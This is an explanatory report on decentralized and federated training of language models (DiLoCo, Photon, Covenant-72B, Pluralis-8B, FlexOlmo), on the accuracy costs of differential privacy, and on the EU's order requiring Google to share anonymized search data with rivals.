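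A gradient has one number for every parameter, so the gradient for DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion numbers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), exchanging it once over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would take about eight days. Training such a model takes about 235,000 steps, so exchanging the gradient at every step would take about 5,000 years.

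Data centres avoid the problem with links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Data centres also need stable hardware, because one failed chip holds up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time. On the internet, where participants may leave every few minutes, a run that had to restart after every departure would make almost no progress.

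### Many local steps, then one exchange

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, adapts federated averaging to language models. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before it exchanges anything with the others. These are the inner steps, in which site m updates its copy θ_m using the gradient g_m from its own text:

θ_m ← InnerOpt(θ_m, g_m)

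InnerOpt is an ordinary training algorithm, usually one named AdamW. After H inner steps, the sites take one outer step together:

Δ = average over all sites of (θ − θ_m)

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)

Here θ is the shared model from the start of the round, and η is the size of the outer step. Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0 and two sites move it to 2.4 and 3.2. Then Δ is −0.8. Subtracting Δ from 2.0 would give 2.8, the average of the two sites' values, as in federated averaging. DiLoCo adds the momentum term v, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so the shared model moves further when the sites keep moving a parameter in the same direction.

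*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates how fast the links must be for the chips to spend half their time computing. For a model with 10 billion parameters, data-parallel training needs 105 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needs 1.4 gigabits per second with 100 local steps and 0.5 with 300. A business can buy a connection that fast, but 0.5 gigabits per second is about eight times the upload speed of the home connection above.

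The researchers, all at Google, also measured what the longer gaps do to the model. They compared loss at the same model size and the same number of training tokens, with 30 local steps per round:

| Parameters | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
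| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

DiLoCo's losses are close to those of data-parallel training, and it does relatively better as models grow. With two copies, it beats data-parallel training from 2.4 billion parameters up. But that advantage comes from the outer step, which a company with a single data centre can also use. The one-copy column, where nothing is split, is therefore the fairer baseline. Splitting a 2.4-billion-parameter model's training among eight copies adds 0.034 to the loss compared with that baseline. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight reduces performance as much as giving up a third of the computing power, and that 10,000 copies might need six times the computing power of central training.

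The theory from Chen and colleagues described earlier is more pessimistic, but they tested it on image models. Google's results are better evidence about language models, although Google tested no more than eight copies.

These results also come from an easy case. Charles and colleagues used C4, a public collection of web text, and divided it evenly among copies of the model, so every copy trained on the same mixture. A law firm and a hospital hold different kinds of text, so training on their data would pull the shared model in different directions.

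### Federated pretraining in practice

The original case for training language models this way was about data. In *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) argued that most of the world's text sits with private organizations that will not share it, and that no single organization owns enough to train a leading model. Federations would give organizations with a lot of data a role that otherwise goes to those with a lot of chips. By then, their system, Photon, had trained models with up to 7 billion parameters.

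A year later, Sani, Iacob and Lane (2025), in *Photon*, reported on a 13-billion-parameter model trained by four clients. They say Photon models reached lower perplexity than centrally trained ones, by up to about 17 percent at 7 billion parameters. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so 17 percent corresponds to a difference in loss of 0.19, compared with 0.009 for the largest gain from DiLoCo in the table above. Photon combined small batches with unusually high learning rates, and this difference in settings probably explains more of its advantage than federation does.

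The speed comparison has a similar weakness, because the central method ran over links of 10 gigabits per second, which no large developer would use inside a data centre. Photon trained the 7-billion-parameter model in 95.6 hours, while the central method took 147.9 hours to reach the same perplexity. The central method spent 97.2 of those hours communicating and about 51 computing, while Photon spent 95.5 hours computing. Photon is a good way to train over slow links, but it requires nearly twice as much computation as the central method.

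Later runs brought in many more participants:

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Loss against central training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon (2025) | 13 billion | 4 | Lower, according to its developers |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 17 on average, 20 at most | No matched comparison |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 computers over 40 days | Within a small margin |

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who could join without permission and earned rewards through a blockchain. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then shared a compressed update containing only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept most of what they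 had left out for the next round.

Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. Those figures are inconsistent, because each participant had to download up to 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The figures would be consistent if the limit was 500 megabytes per second, eight times as fast. In that case, the run needed much faster connections than the term "commodity internet" suggests.

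The only centrally trained models available for comparison with Covenant-72B came from other developers. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3. Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it came out in 2023, and Covenant-72B had newer, better-filtered web text. The result shows that the method can produce a decent large model, but not how much loss the method adds.

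The evidence is better for Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained, because they compared it with a central reference run. They also trained it on weaker hardware. A consumer graphics card cannot hold the whole model, so they divided its layers into seven stages and gave each computer one stage. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run still processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a central cluster. Splitting the model this way could matter for control as well as cost, because no participant ever held the complete model and so none could simply copy it and leave.

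### Separate modules that owners can withdraw

In all these systems, the participants have to train at the same time and keep exchanging updates. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed that requirement. Their method, developed at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, builds a mixture-of-experts model from parts that each owner trains alone:

1. The institute trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
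2. Each owner adds a second expert module, which starts as a duplicate of the public one, and trains only the new module on its own data. The public module stays frozen.
3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers, r, that describes what kind of text its module is good at.
4. The owners send in their modules and lists, and the institute puts them side by side in one model.

For each token x, a component called the router scores every module:

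score of module i = r_i · x + b_i

The product r_i · x is large when the token resembles the owner's data. The constant b_i is negative for the owners' modules, because each was trained in competition with only the public module and the model would otherwise select it for too many tokens. The model runs the modules with the highest scores and averages their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.

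The owners' modules can be combined, even though they were never trained together, because each was trained to work with the same frozen public module. When the researchers left out this step, the merged model's average test score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's.

An owner withdraws by having its module and list deleted. No other part of the model was trained on the owner's data, so no retraining is necessary. In a test, removing the module trained on news made the model worse at writing news and changed little else. With federated averaging, by contrast, each member's data affect every parameter, and nobody can cleanly remove them. Deleting a module does not, however, change copies of the merged model that others have already downloaded.

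Shi and colleagues compared the method with central training on four datasets: public text, mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Public model trained further on mathematics alone | 42.5 |
| Best earlier way of combining separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| All data together, same computing power | 46.3 |
| All data together, twice the computing power | 51.5 |

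FlexOlmo scores higher than a central model trained with equal computing power, but that central model saw only half the data. The last row is a better guide to what owners lose by not pooling. Measured from the public model, FlexOlmo captures 75 percent of the gain from pooling. The owner of the mathematics data could already score 42.5 alone, and measured from that score, FlexOlmo captures 59 percent of the gain. Both shares are lower than the share the brain-tumour federation achieved with repeated averaging.

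About two-thirds of FlexOlmo's improvement over the public model came from mathematics and programming tests, which the public model almost entirely failed. The paper's headline figure is a 41 percent improvement over the public model, but the averages in its tables rise by 30 percent with four datasets and 24 percent with eight. The "private" datasets were stand-ins that the researchers assembled from text they could get themselves, such as old Reddit posts.

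### Spreading computing power is not the same as protecting data

A decentralized training method can use chips in many places without helping a model learn from data that their owners won't release. Enthusiasts for decentralized training often confuse these two aims.

Large companies want to spread their computing power across several sites for reasons unrelated to privacy. Clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips are outgrowing the power and cooling that a single data centre can provide, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Google had already trained Gemini at more than one site, as Lockwood notes in *multicluster training*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over data centres near 23 existing gas power plants. In each case one company would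 still own the data and the finished model.

The volunteer runs used public data too. Pluralis-8B trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and Covenant-72B trained mostly on a public web collection. Photon's developers split up public datasets to imitate separate owners.

Private data would be hard to use in these systems. Strangers could join the training of Covenant-72B, so it needed a way to catch participants who copied others' work. A validator gave each participant certain texts to train on, then tested whether the participant's update improved the model more on those texts than on others. This test requires the validator to have the texts. Pluralis-8B sends every batch of text through other people's computers. Open participation makes it harder to keep data private in these systems, and a federation of known institutions with contracts could do so more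 easily.

A model can also reveal some of its training data, even when the data stay with their owners. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether any of ten attempts closely reproduced the text that followed. The model trained on mathematics alone reproduced the text for 1.6 percent of the documents, and FlexOlmo for 0.7 percent. A model that was not trained on the documents did so for 0.1 percent, since some text is easy to guess.

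### The size gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for a training run at six operations per parameter per token. It allows a rough update:

| Run | Arithmetic operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as much |
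| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 times as much |
| Marin 535B (planned) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 times as much |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | – |

Marin is an open research project rather than a volunteer network. It had started training this model on donated chips by early September 2026 and expected to finish pretraining on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The planned run needs about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B. (The estimate counts only the 23 billion parameters that the model uses for each token.)

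Measured against Grok 4, the gap has not closed. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026, but developers have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that pace has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs are now about ten times bigger than Grok 4, and the gap is closer to a factor of 10,000.

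A larger volunteer model may already exist. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the company Macrocosmos has passed Covenant-72B with a 100-billion-parameter model. Its training run may not have used more computing power, since that also depends on the number of tokens.

Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle, because developers can still combine several ways of compressing updates. Gathering enough chips is harder. The Covenant-72B project asked each participant for at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre chips, so if everyone supplied only the minimum, an average of about 135 chips were contributing at any time. The researchers had fewer participants than planned and had to extend the training schedule.

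Past projects suggest how large such networks might grow. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI estimates that 100 days at that speed would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, released in 2023. Bitcoin's hardware cost about $30 billion, which could buy enough AI chips for a frontier training run. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and nobody has shown that training a shared model can pay comparably.

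Internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, which would close the gap in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will and does not expect internet training to catch up this decade. Growth can easily stall, as the network behind Covenant-72B shows. The model's team left the network in April 2026, a month after announcing the model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes their successors' promise to train a model with a trillion parameters, but Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, a model since trained on the network, has 10 billion.

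No federation has matched a frontier model. The best comparison so far puts Covenant-72B level with a model Meta released almost three years earlier, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes it as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. Federations have had far too little computing power, and the small losses in Google's tests suggest that the method itself is not the main reason for the gap. None of the large runs has tested whether private data could make up for some of the missing computing power.

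Building on a finished model is more promising than starting from nothing. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used a network of more than 800 computers to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning. Most of the work in this kind of training is generating attempts at problems, which each computer can do separately using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code modules to a model that the Allen Institute had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and its average score rose from 43.1 to 52.8. When the institute continued training the model itself with the same computing power, the score reached 49.8. The merged model needs 2.5 times as much computation to run, and its owners still depend on someone with a large cluster to release the starting model.

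## What privacy protection costs in accuracy

Federated learning leaves records with their holders, but every update is computed from those records and can reveal something about them. An update from a clinic with a single patient is entirely about that patient. Finished models can also reveal their training data. *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google report on a language model trained with privacy protection, found memorized training text in every Gemma model it tested that was trained without that protection.

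Many data holders will therefore want more protection before they join a federation. If that protection makes the shared model much worse, the federation may no longer match a central pool, which is what claim 5 is about.

### Three protections

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each holder's update | The coordinator | Time and communication |
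| Secure hardware | Data and model during the computation | Whoever runs the computers | Time and money |
| Differential privacy | Any one person's influence on the result | Anyone who sees the result | Accuracy |

With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates. Each pair of holders agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and the secret numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 90 for B and C. A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, B sends 7 − 50 + 90 = 47, and C sends 1 − 20 − 90 = −109. Each message looks random, but the three add up to 12, the sum of the true updates.

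Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the exact sum of the updates, so the model loses no accuracy. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) reports that training still worked in simulated federations of 10, 40 and 70 clients, but the overhead of the basic method rose substantially with the number of clients. According to *DisAgg* (2026), newer protocols need only one message per participant in each round but require more cryptographic work. A coordinator that sees only sums is also less likely to notice a faulty update, such as one from the site that outlined tumours incorrectly.

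Secure hardware keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so the company that operates the computer cannot read it. The processor also signs a record of the software it has loaded, which data holders can check before they send any data.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed training on eight chips by 10 to 13 percent and running a well-configured model by 1 to 3 percent. Poor configurations caused slowdowns of 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work at a company in this business, but Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, report a similar slowdown of 4 to 8 percent for running models on an older chip. Neither figure shows that the protection is unbreakable, and current secure hardware has known weaknesses.

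### How differential privacy works

Secure aggregation and secure hardware protect the training process, but they put no limit on what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does. A training method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible models:

P(model in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, second dataset) + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means that the result would have been almost as likely without that person's data. With an ε of 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by up to about 11 percent. With an ε of 1, the data can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and with an ε of 10, by up to 22,000. The second number, δ (delta), is a small probability added to that limit, often one in 100 million or less.

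Developers usually reach such a guarantee by changing each training step:

1. Take a batch of records and calculate the gradient for each record separately.
2. Clip the gradients by shortening any that exceed a fixed length, so that no record can move the model far.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise, large enough to hide the influence one record still has.
4. Update the model with the noisy average.

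Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε the developer will allow. The developer must also decide whether the guarantee covers a person, a record or a passage of text. A guarantee for single records protects a patient with fifty records less than a patient with one.

In a federation, the total noise depends on who adds it and who can see the separate updates. If ten holders don't trust the coordinator, each can add enough noise to protect its own update, but the noise in the sum is then √10, or about 3.2, times as large as one holder's. With secure aggregation, nobody sees the separate updates, so each holder can add noise with a tenth of that variance and the sum still has enough to protect each update. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes such cryptographic schemes as fragile and resource-intensive, and recommends secure hardware instead.

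### Why privacy favours large pools

The noise has to hide one person, however many others there are. Suppose the hospital from earlier, where 20 percent of patients get a side effect, publishes the number of affected patients with an ε of 0.1. One patient can change the count by at most 1. The standard method then adds noise that typically shifts the count by 14 patients, whether the hospital has a hundred patients or a hundred thousand. The table shows the typical error in the estimated share, in percentage points:

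| Patients | Error without privacy | Error from the noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The error from the noise added for privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the ordinary error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Privacy protection therefore raises the error by half for a hospital with 1,000 patients but by only 6 percent for a federation of ten such hospitals. Pooling reduces the error to 22 percent of a single hospital's with privacy protection, compared with 32 percent without it. The marginal return to data still diminishes, but privacy protection gives a small holder more to gain from joining a large federation and gives a large firm a bigger lead over a small one.

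The same table applies to groups within a dataset. Suppose 100 of a federation's 100,000 patients have a rare genetic condition, and the federation publishes a separate count of how many of them have the side effect. The true count is about 20, so noise of 14 patients makes the published figure nearly useless. The figure for everyone else is about as accurate as it would be without privacy protection.

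Training a model takes thousands of noisy steps instead of one. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which the noise grows with the square root of the number of steps and is inversely proportional to the number of records times ε. A federation with ten times as many records can therefore offer an ε one-tenth as large with the same noise.

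Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, which learns from millions of users, is an example of this. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that good models are hard to combine with strong privacy, especially when few users contribute. Google has since reduced the loss of accuracy through better engineering, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones now upload encrypted data, and only publicly listed programs running inside secure hardware can process it.

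For a Japanese model, the new system gathered data from 17.8 million phones in about six days, while the old one took 38 days to gather data from 8.5 million because many phones were never selected or dropped out. The new system can also spread each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model, no phone's data entered more than three of 5,000 training rounds, compared with up to eight before, so the same privacy guarantee needed little more than half as much noise.

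In a live test, an English model from the new system matched the existing model on typing speed and corrections with a third of the privacy budget. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The models are tiny, with at most 10 million parameters. The data also leave the phones, so the system is no longer strictly federated learning. It is closer to a central pool that its operator cannot read.

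### Language models with differential privacy

Privacy protection reduces accuracy much more for large language models. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many levels of noise. They then calculated how best to use a given amount of data, computing power and privacy budget, assuming that each person contributes one passage of text.

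With 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for an ordinary model. The benefit of extra computing power also levels off much sooner. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, going beyond about 10^20 operations improves the model little. In the experiments on repeated text described earlier, computing power could replace some missing data, but under differential privacy, a developer that reaches this limit needs more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee.

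McKenna and colleagues calculated that increasing only the data or only the computing power soon stops reducing the noise, while increasing both keeps reducing it. That favours firms that have plenty of both. For a private model with a billion parameters, they suggest collecting data from a billion people, which few federations could do, and using an ε of about 10 and 10^23 operations.

Google then trained VaultGemma, a model of that size, with an ε of at most 2. The stricter setting was feasible because the guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens instead of people, and the dataset of 13 trillion tokens contains nearly 13 billion such passages. The protection is weaker for anything that appears in several passages. Some documents appeared up to seven times, and at seven appearances the guarantee weakens to an ε of about 14.

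Training used 2,048 of Google's own AI chips. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 passages, so the model processed 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the data. Training took 3.2 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is two-thirds of the operations used to train Covenant-72B, which has about 70 times as many parameters.

The report compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. The table shows scores in percent:

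| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing sensible endings) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. The gap is widest on factual questions, where Google's privately trained model, VaultGemma, scores little more than a quarter as high as its ordinary counterpart.

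In return, Google detected no memorized text in VaultGemma when it tested about a million training samples. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the passages most likely to be memorized. Repeated passages are the obvious worry, because the privacy guarantee covers each copy separately.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the weakness on facts in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

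Most federations would start from a public model and use differential privacy only when they train it further on their own data. Ramesh and colleagues tested this too, by training an older open-weight model on about 20,000 new Wikipedia articles. The table shows the percentage of correct claims:

| Training on the new articles | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| With ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
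| With ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

With an ε of 16, which is a weak privacy guarantee, private training achieved about a fifth of the possible gain on AI topics and a little over a third on science. With an ε of 8, it achieved none of the gain on AI topics. These shares are rough because the differences are small, and a federation with millions of documents would probably lose less because of its scale. Still, they are far below the 96 percent of the pooling gain that the average institution got in the brain-tumour experiment.

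### Why rare records lose most

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record. This has little effect on common patterns, because thousands of other records show the same thing. But a rare pattern may appear in only one record, so the model may fail to learn it.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman 2019) analyzes how much accuracy a model loses if it cannot memorize such records. In many datasets, a few types of example are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. When a type appears only once, the data don't show whether it will appear again. A model that ignores all these one-off examples loses accuracy on the types that do recur, so the most accurate model memorizes them all.

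Feldman gives an example with 50,000 records and 50,000 possible types, where the most common type is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. About 17 percent of the records are the only ones of their type. If a model must sort records into ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15 percent. A model that does not learn from those unique records has an error rate of about 22 percent.

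The definition of differential privacy shows why a private model is in this position. Suppose that a model trained without a certain record would classify it correctly only by chance, 10 percent of the time. With an ε of 1, including the record in training can raise that to at most 2.7 × 10 = 27 percent, ignoring the tiny δ. Without privacy, the model could learn the right answer from the record.

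Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear in training data for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on 30 made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The facts make up only 580 sentences per pass, so the problem is probably less severe with larger datasets.

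Clipping adds to the problem by shortening the longest gradients, which tend to come from unfamiliar records because the model makes its largest errors on them. If the limit is 1, a common record with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps its full influence, while a rare one with a gradient of length 5 loses 80 percent. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that small groups often lose accuracy in private training. It also reports that keeping the clipping limit from falling too low significantly improved results for the worst-served class.

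Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on typical and unusual images in two standard collections. Ordinary training was about equally accurate on both kinds, but private training with an ε of 8 was clearly less accurate on the unusual images. Their theory, which covers simple networks, also implies that adding unusual training examples can stop helping once the noise added for privacy is large enough.

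Evidence on groups of people is less uniform. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that small groups stand out in data and may need extra noise. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), strong privacy protection put the minority group at a disadvantage when the researchers modelled each group separately, but it had no visible effect on one simple method. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that most groups kept acceptable accuracy while a few learned almost nothing, and that privileged groups had the heaviest losses. How well a group fares therefore depends on the method and the data as well as its size.

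Extra data help most with rare cases, such as unusual diseases or rare search queries, but differential privacy tends to remove most of the benefit for those cases. A federation can recruit more members until such cases are less rare in its data, which again favours size. It can also rely on secure aggregation and secure hardware alone, which preserve accuracy, and restrict who may use the finished model. That may suit a few hospitals with a contract between them, but not a federation that wants to publish its model.

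The owner of a central pool faces the same risk of leaks but can choose how much protection to apply. If it trains without noise while a federation has to add noise to persuade members to join, the owner has an advantage on rare cases, and better federated training cannot remove it. Rules for anonymizing the search data that Google shares with rivals raise the same conflict between privacy and accuracy, because the rare queries that small search engines need most are the hardest to share safely.

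## What competition law can do about data

Authorities can order a company to share the data it has collected, which could make claim 4, that rivals cannot obtain equivalent data, untrue. The most ambitious attempt is Europe's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on the largest online platforms. It requires Google to offer other search engines, on fair terms, its records of queries, rankings, views and clicks. Google must first anonymize the personal data of the people who searched. A US court has also ordered Google to share data, as a remedy for an illegal monopoly.

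### Google's first dataset

In March 2024, Google began licensing a European dataset that included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed most of the European Commission's 300-page decision on the matter, reports that Google's privacy thresholds removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries but only 30 to 40 percent of searches.

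Most searches therefore remained, but they were for common queries, for which even Cliqz had nearly enough data. The missing searches were for rare queries, and those queries explained most of Google's lead over Cliqz. A lower threshold would not have kept many of them. Over 13 months, 80 to 90 percent of unique queries worldwide are each entered by only one user, so even a threshold of two users would have removed those.

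The dataset also gave quarterly totals and averages instead of individual searches, and it was 4.5 months old on average when it arrived. Three months of data for all of Europe cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. The lowest price was for companies with less than €50 million in revenue, and a year's data would have cost such a company at least an eighth of its revenue. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample.

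### What the Commission ordered

On July 16, 2026 the Commission set new terms:

| | Google's first dataset | The Commission's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Which queries qualify | At least 30 signed-in users typed the identical query | More than 50 signed-in users searched for each part of the query |
| Unique queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form | Quarterly totals and averages | Individual searches |
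| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days |
| User's location | Country | Region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Behaviour recorded | Clicks | Clicks, viewing time, scrolling and returns to the results page |
| Price | €1.50–9 per thousand queries | Google's extra costs plus a limited return |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |

Google must anonymize the data in four steps:

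1. It removes account names, internet addresses and the time of each search, keeping only the day.
2. It splits each query into parts, such as single words, full names and street addresses. If 50 or fewer signed-in users have searched for any one part, it drops the whole query. It also drops unusually long queries.
3. It labels each search with a language, region and type of device that at least 1,000 signed-in users shared that day. If the group is too small, Google gives only the country, and if that group is also too small, it drops the search.
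4. It links at most three searches by the same person, and only when one clearly follows from another, such as a corrected spelling.

Few people type exactly "bus from dundrum to red cow", a query about two places in Dublin, so Google's first rule would probably exclude it, but each word is common enough to pass the new rule. A query with a private person's full name would usually fail, because the new rule treats the name as one part.

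The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a question-and-answer document about the decision, states that 95 percent of users are in groups of at least 29,000. This grouping hides a user's language, location and device, but not what the query itself reveals. Unlike differential privacy, it offers no mathematical guarantee.

Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They must also either have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year. Recipients may keep each batch of data for up to 13 months.

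The price covers only what it costs Google to prepare, store and send the data, plus a return on that spending. Recipients share the common costs equally, so the price depends on how many sign up. If the initial work cost €20 million, 20 recipients would pay €1 million each and two would pay €10 million each. Google may charge very large companies such as Microsoft an extra margin, which is sensible because Bing would probably gain much less from the data than a small search engine.

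### No training of general-purpose models

AI chatbots can receive the data if they search the web. Google had excluded them, arguing that they are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that such a chatbot has a language model that writes the answer and a search component that finds pages for it, and that the search component works like any other search engine.

Recipients may use the data only to improve that search component. They can train ranking and retrieval models on it, but not the general-purpose language model that writes the answers. The order could therefore help a chatbot find a better page about a new tax rule, but it doesn't give developers more data for training frontier models.

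The Commission's main worry about AI is that Google will carry its advantage in search into chatbots. It believes Google's search data already makes Google's chatbots better at finding web pages than ChatGPT, Claude or the French assistant Vibe. Prüfer and Schottmüller describe this mechanism of "connected" markets. Gemini has gained users quickly, but ChatGPT still has many times as many sessions, so better retrieval has evidently not been enough for Google to take the lead.

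The order lets OpenAI apply for Google's search records but does not require it to share ChatGPT's conversations with anyone. If Google's data noticeably improve chatbots, OpenAI, which already leads the chatbot market, could be one of the main winners.

### Deadlines and the first appeal

The order is binding, but the procedure that produced it does not allow fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A company that breaks the DMA can still face a separate fine of up to 10 percent of its annual global revenue.

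| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | Publish information for applicants and submit an application form |
| September 2026 | Provide model licence agreements and estimate its costs |
| November 2026 | Finish the anonymized dataset |
| January 2027 | Set final prices and start sharing |

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google European Search Dataset Licensing Program Details* (2026) shows that Google updated its information page on time. On that page, Google promised licence agreements from September 17 and data samples from November 16. Neither Google nor the Commission appears to have confirmed publicly that the samples and the finished dataset were ready in November.

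Google also appealed the order to the EU's General Court in late September, according to Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google asked the court to suspend the order until it rules. If the court agrees, rivals may have to wait years for the data.

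Even without a suspension, Google has an incentive to delay or to make the data less useful. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal analysis, compares the order with patent licensing. A patent owner wants more customers, so regulators mainly have to stop it from overcharging, but Google earns almost nothing from each licence at cost-based prices and strengthens a rival by granting one.

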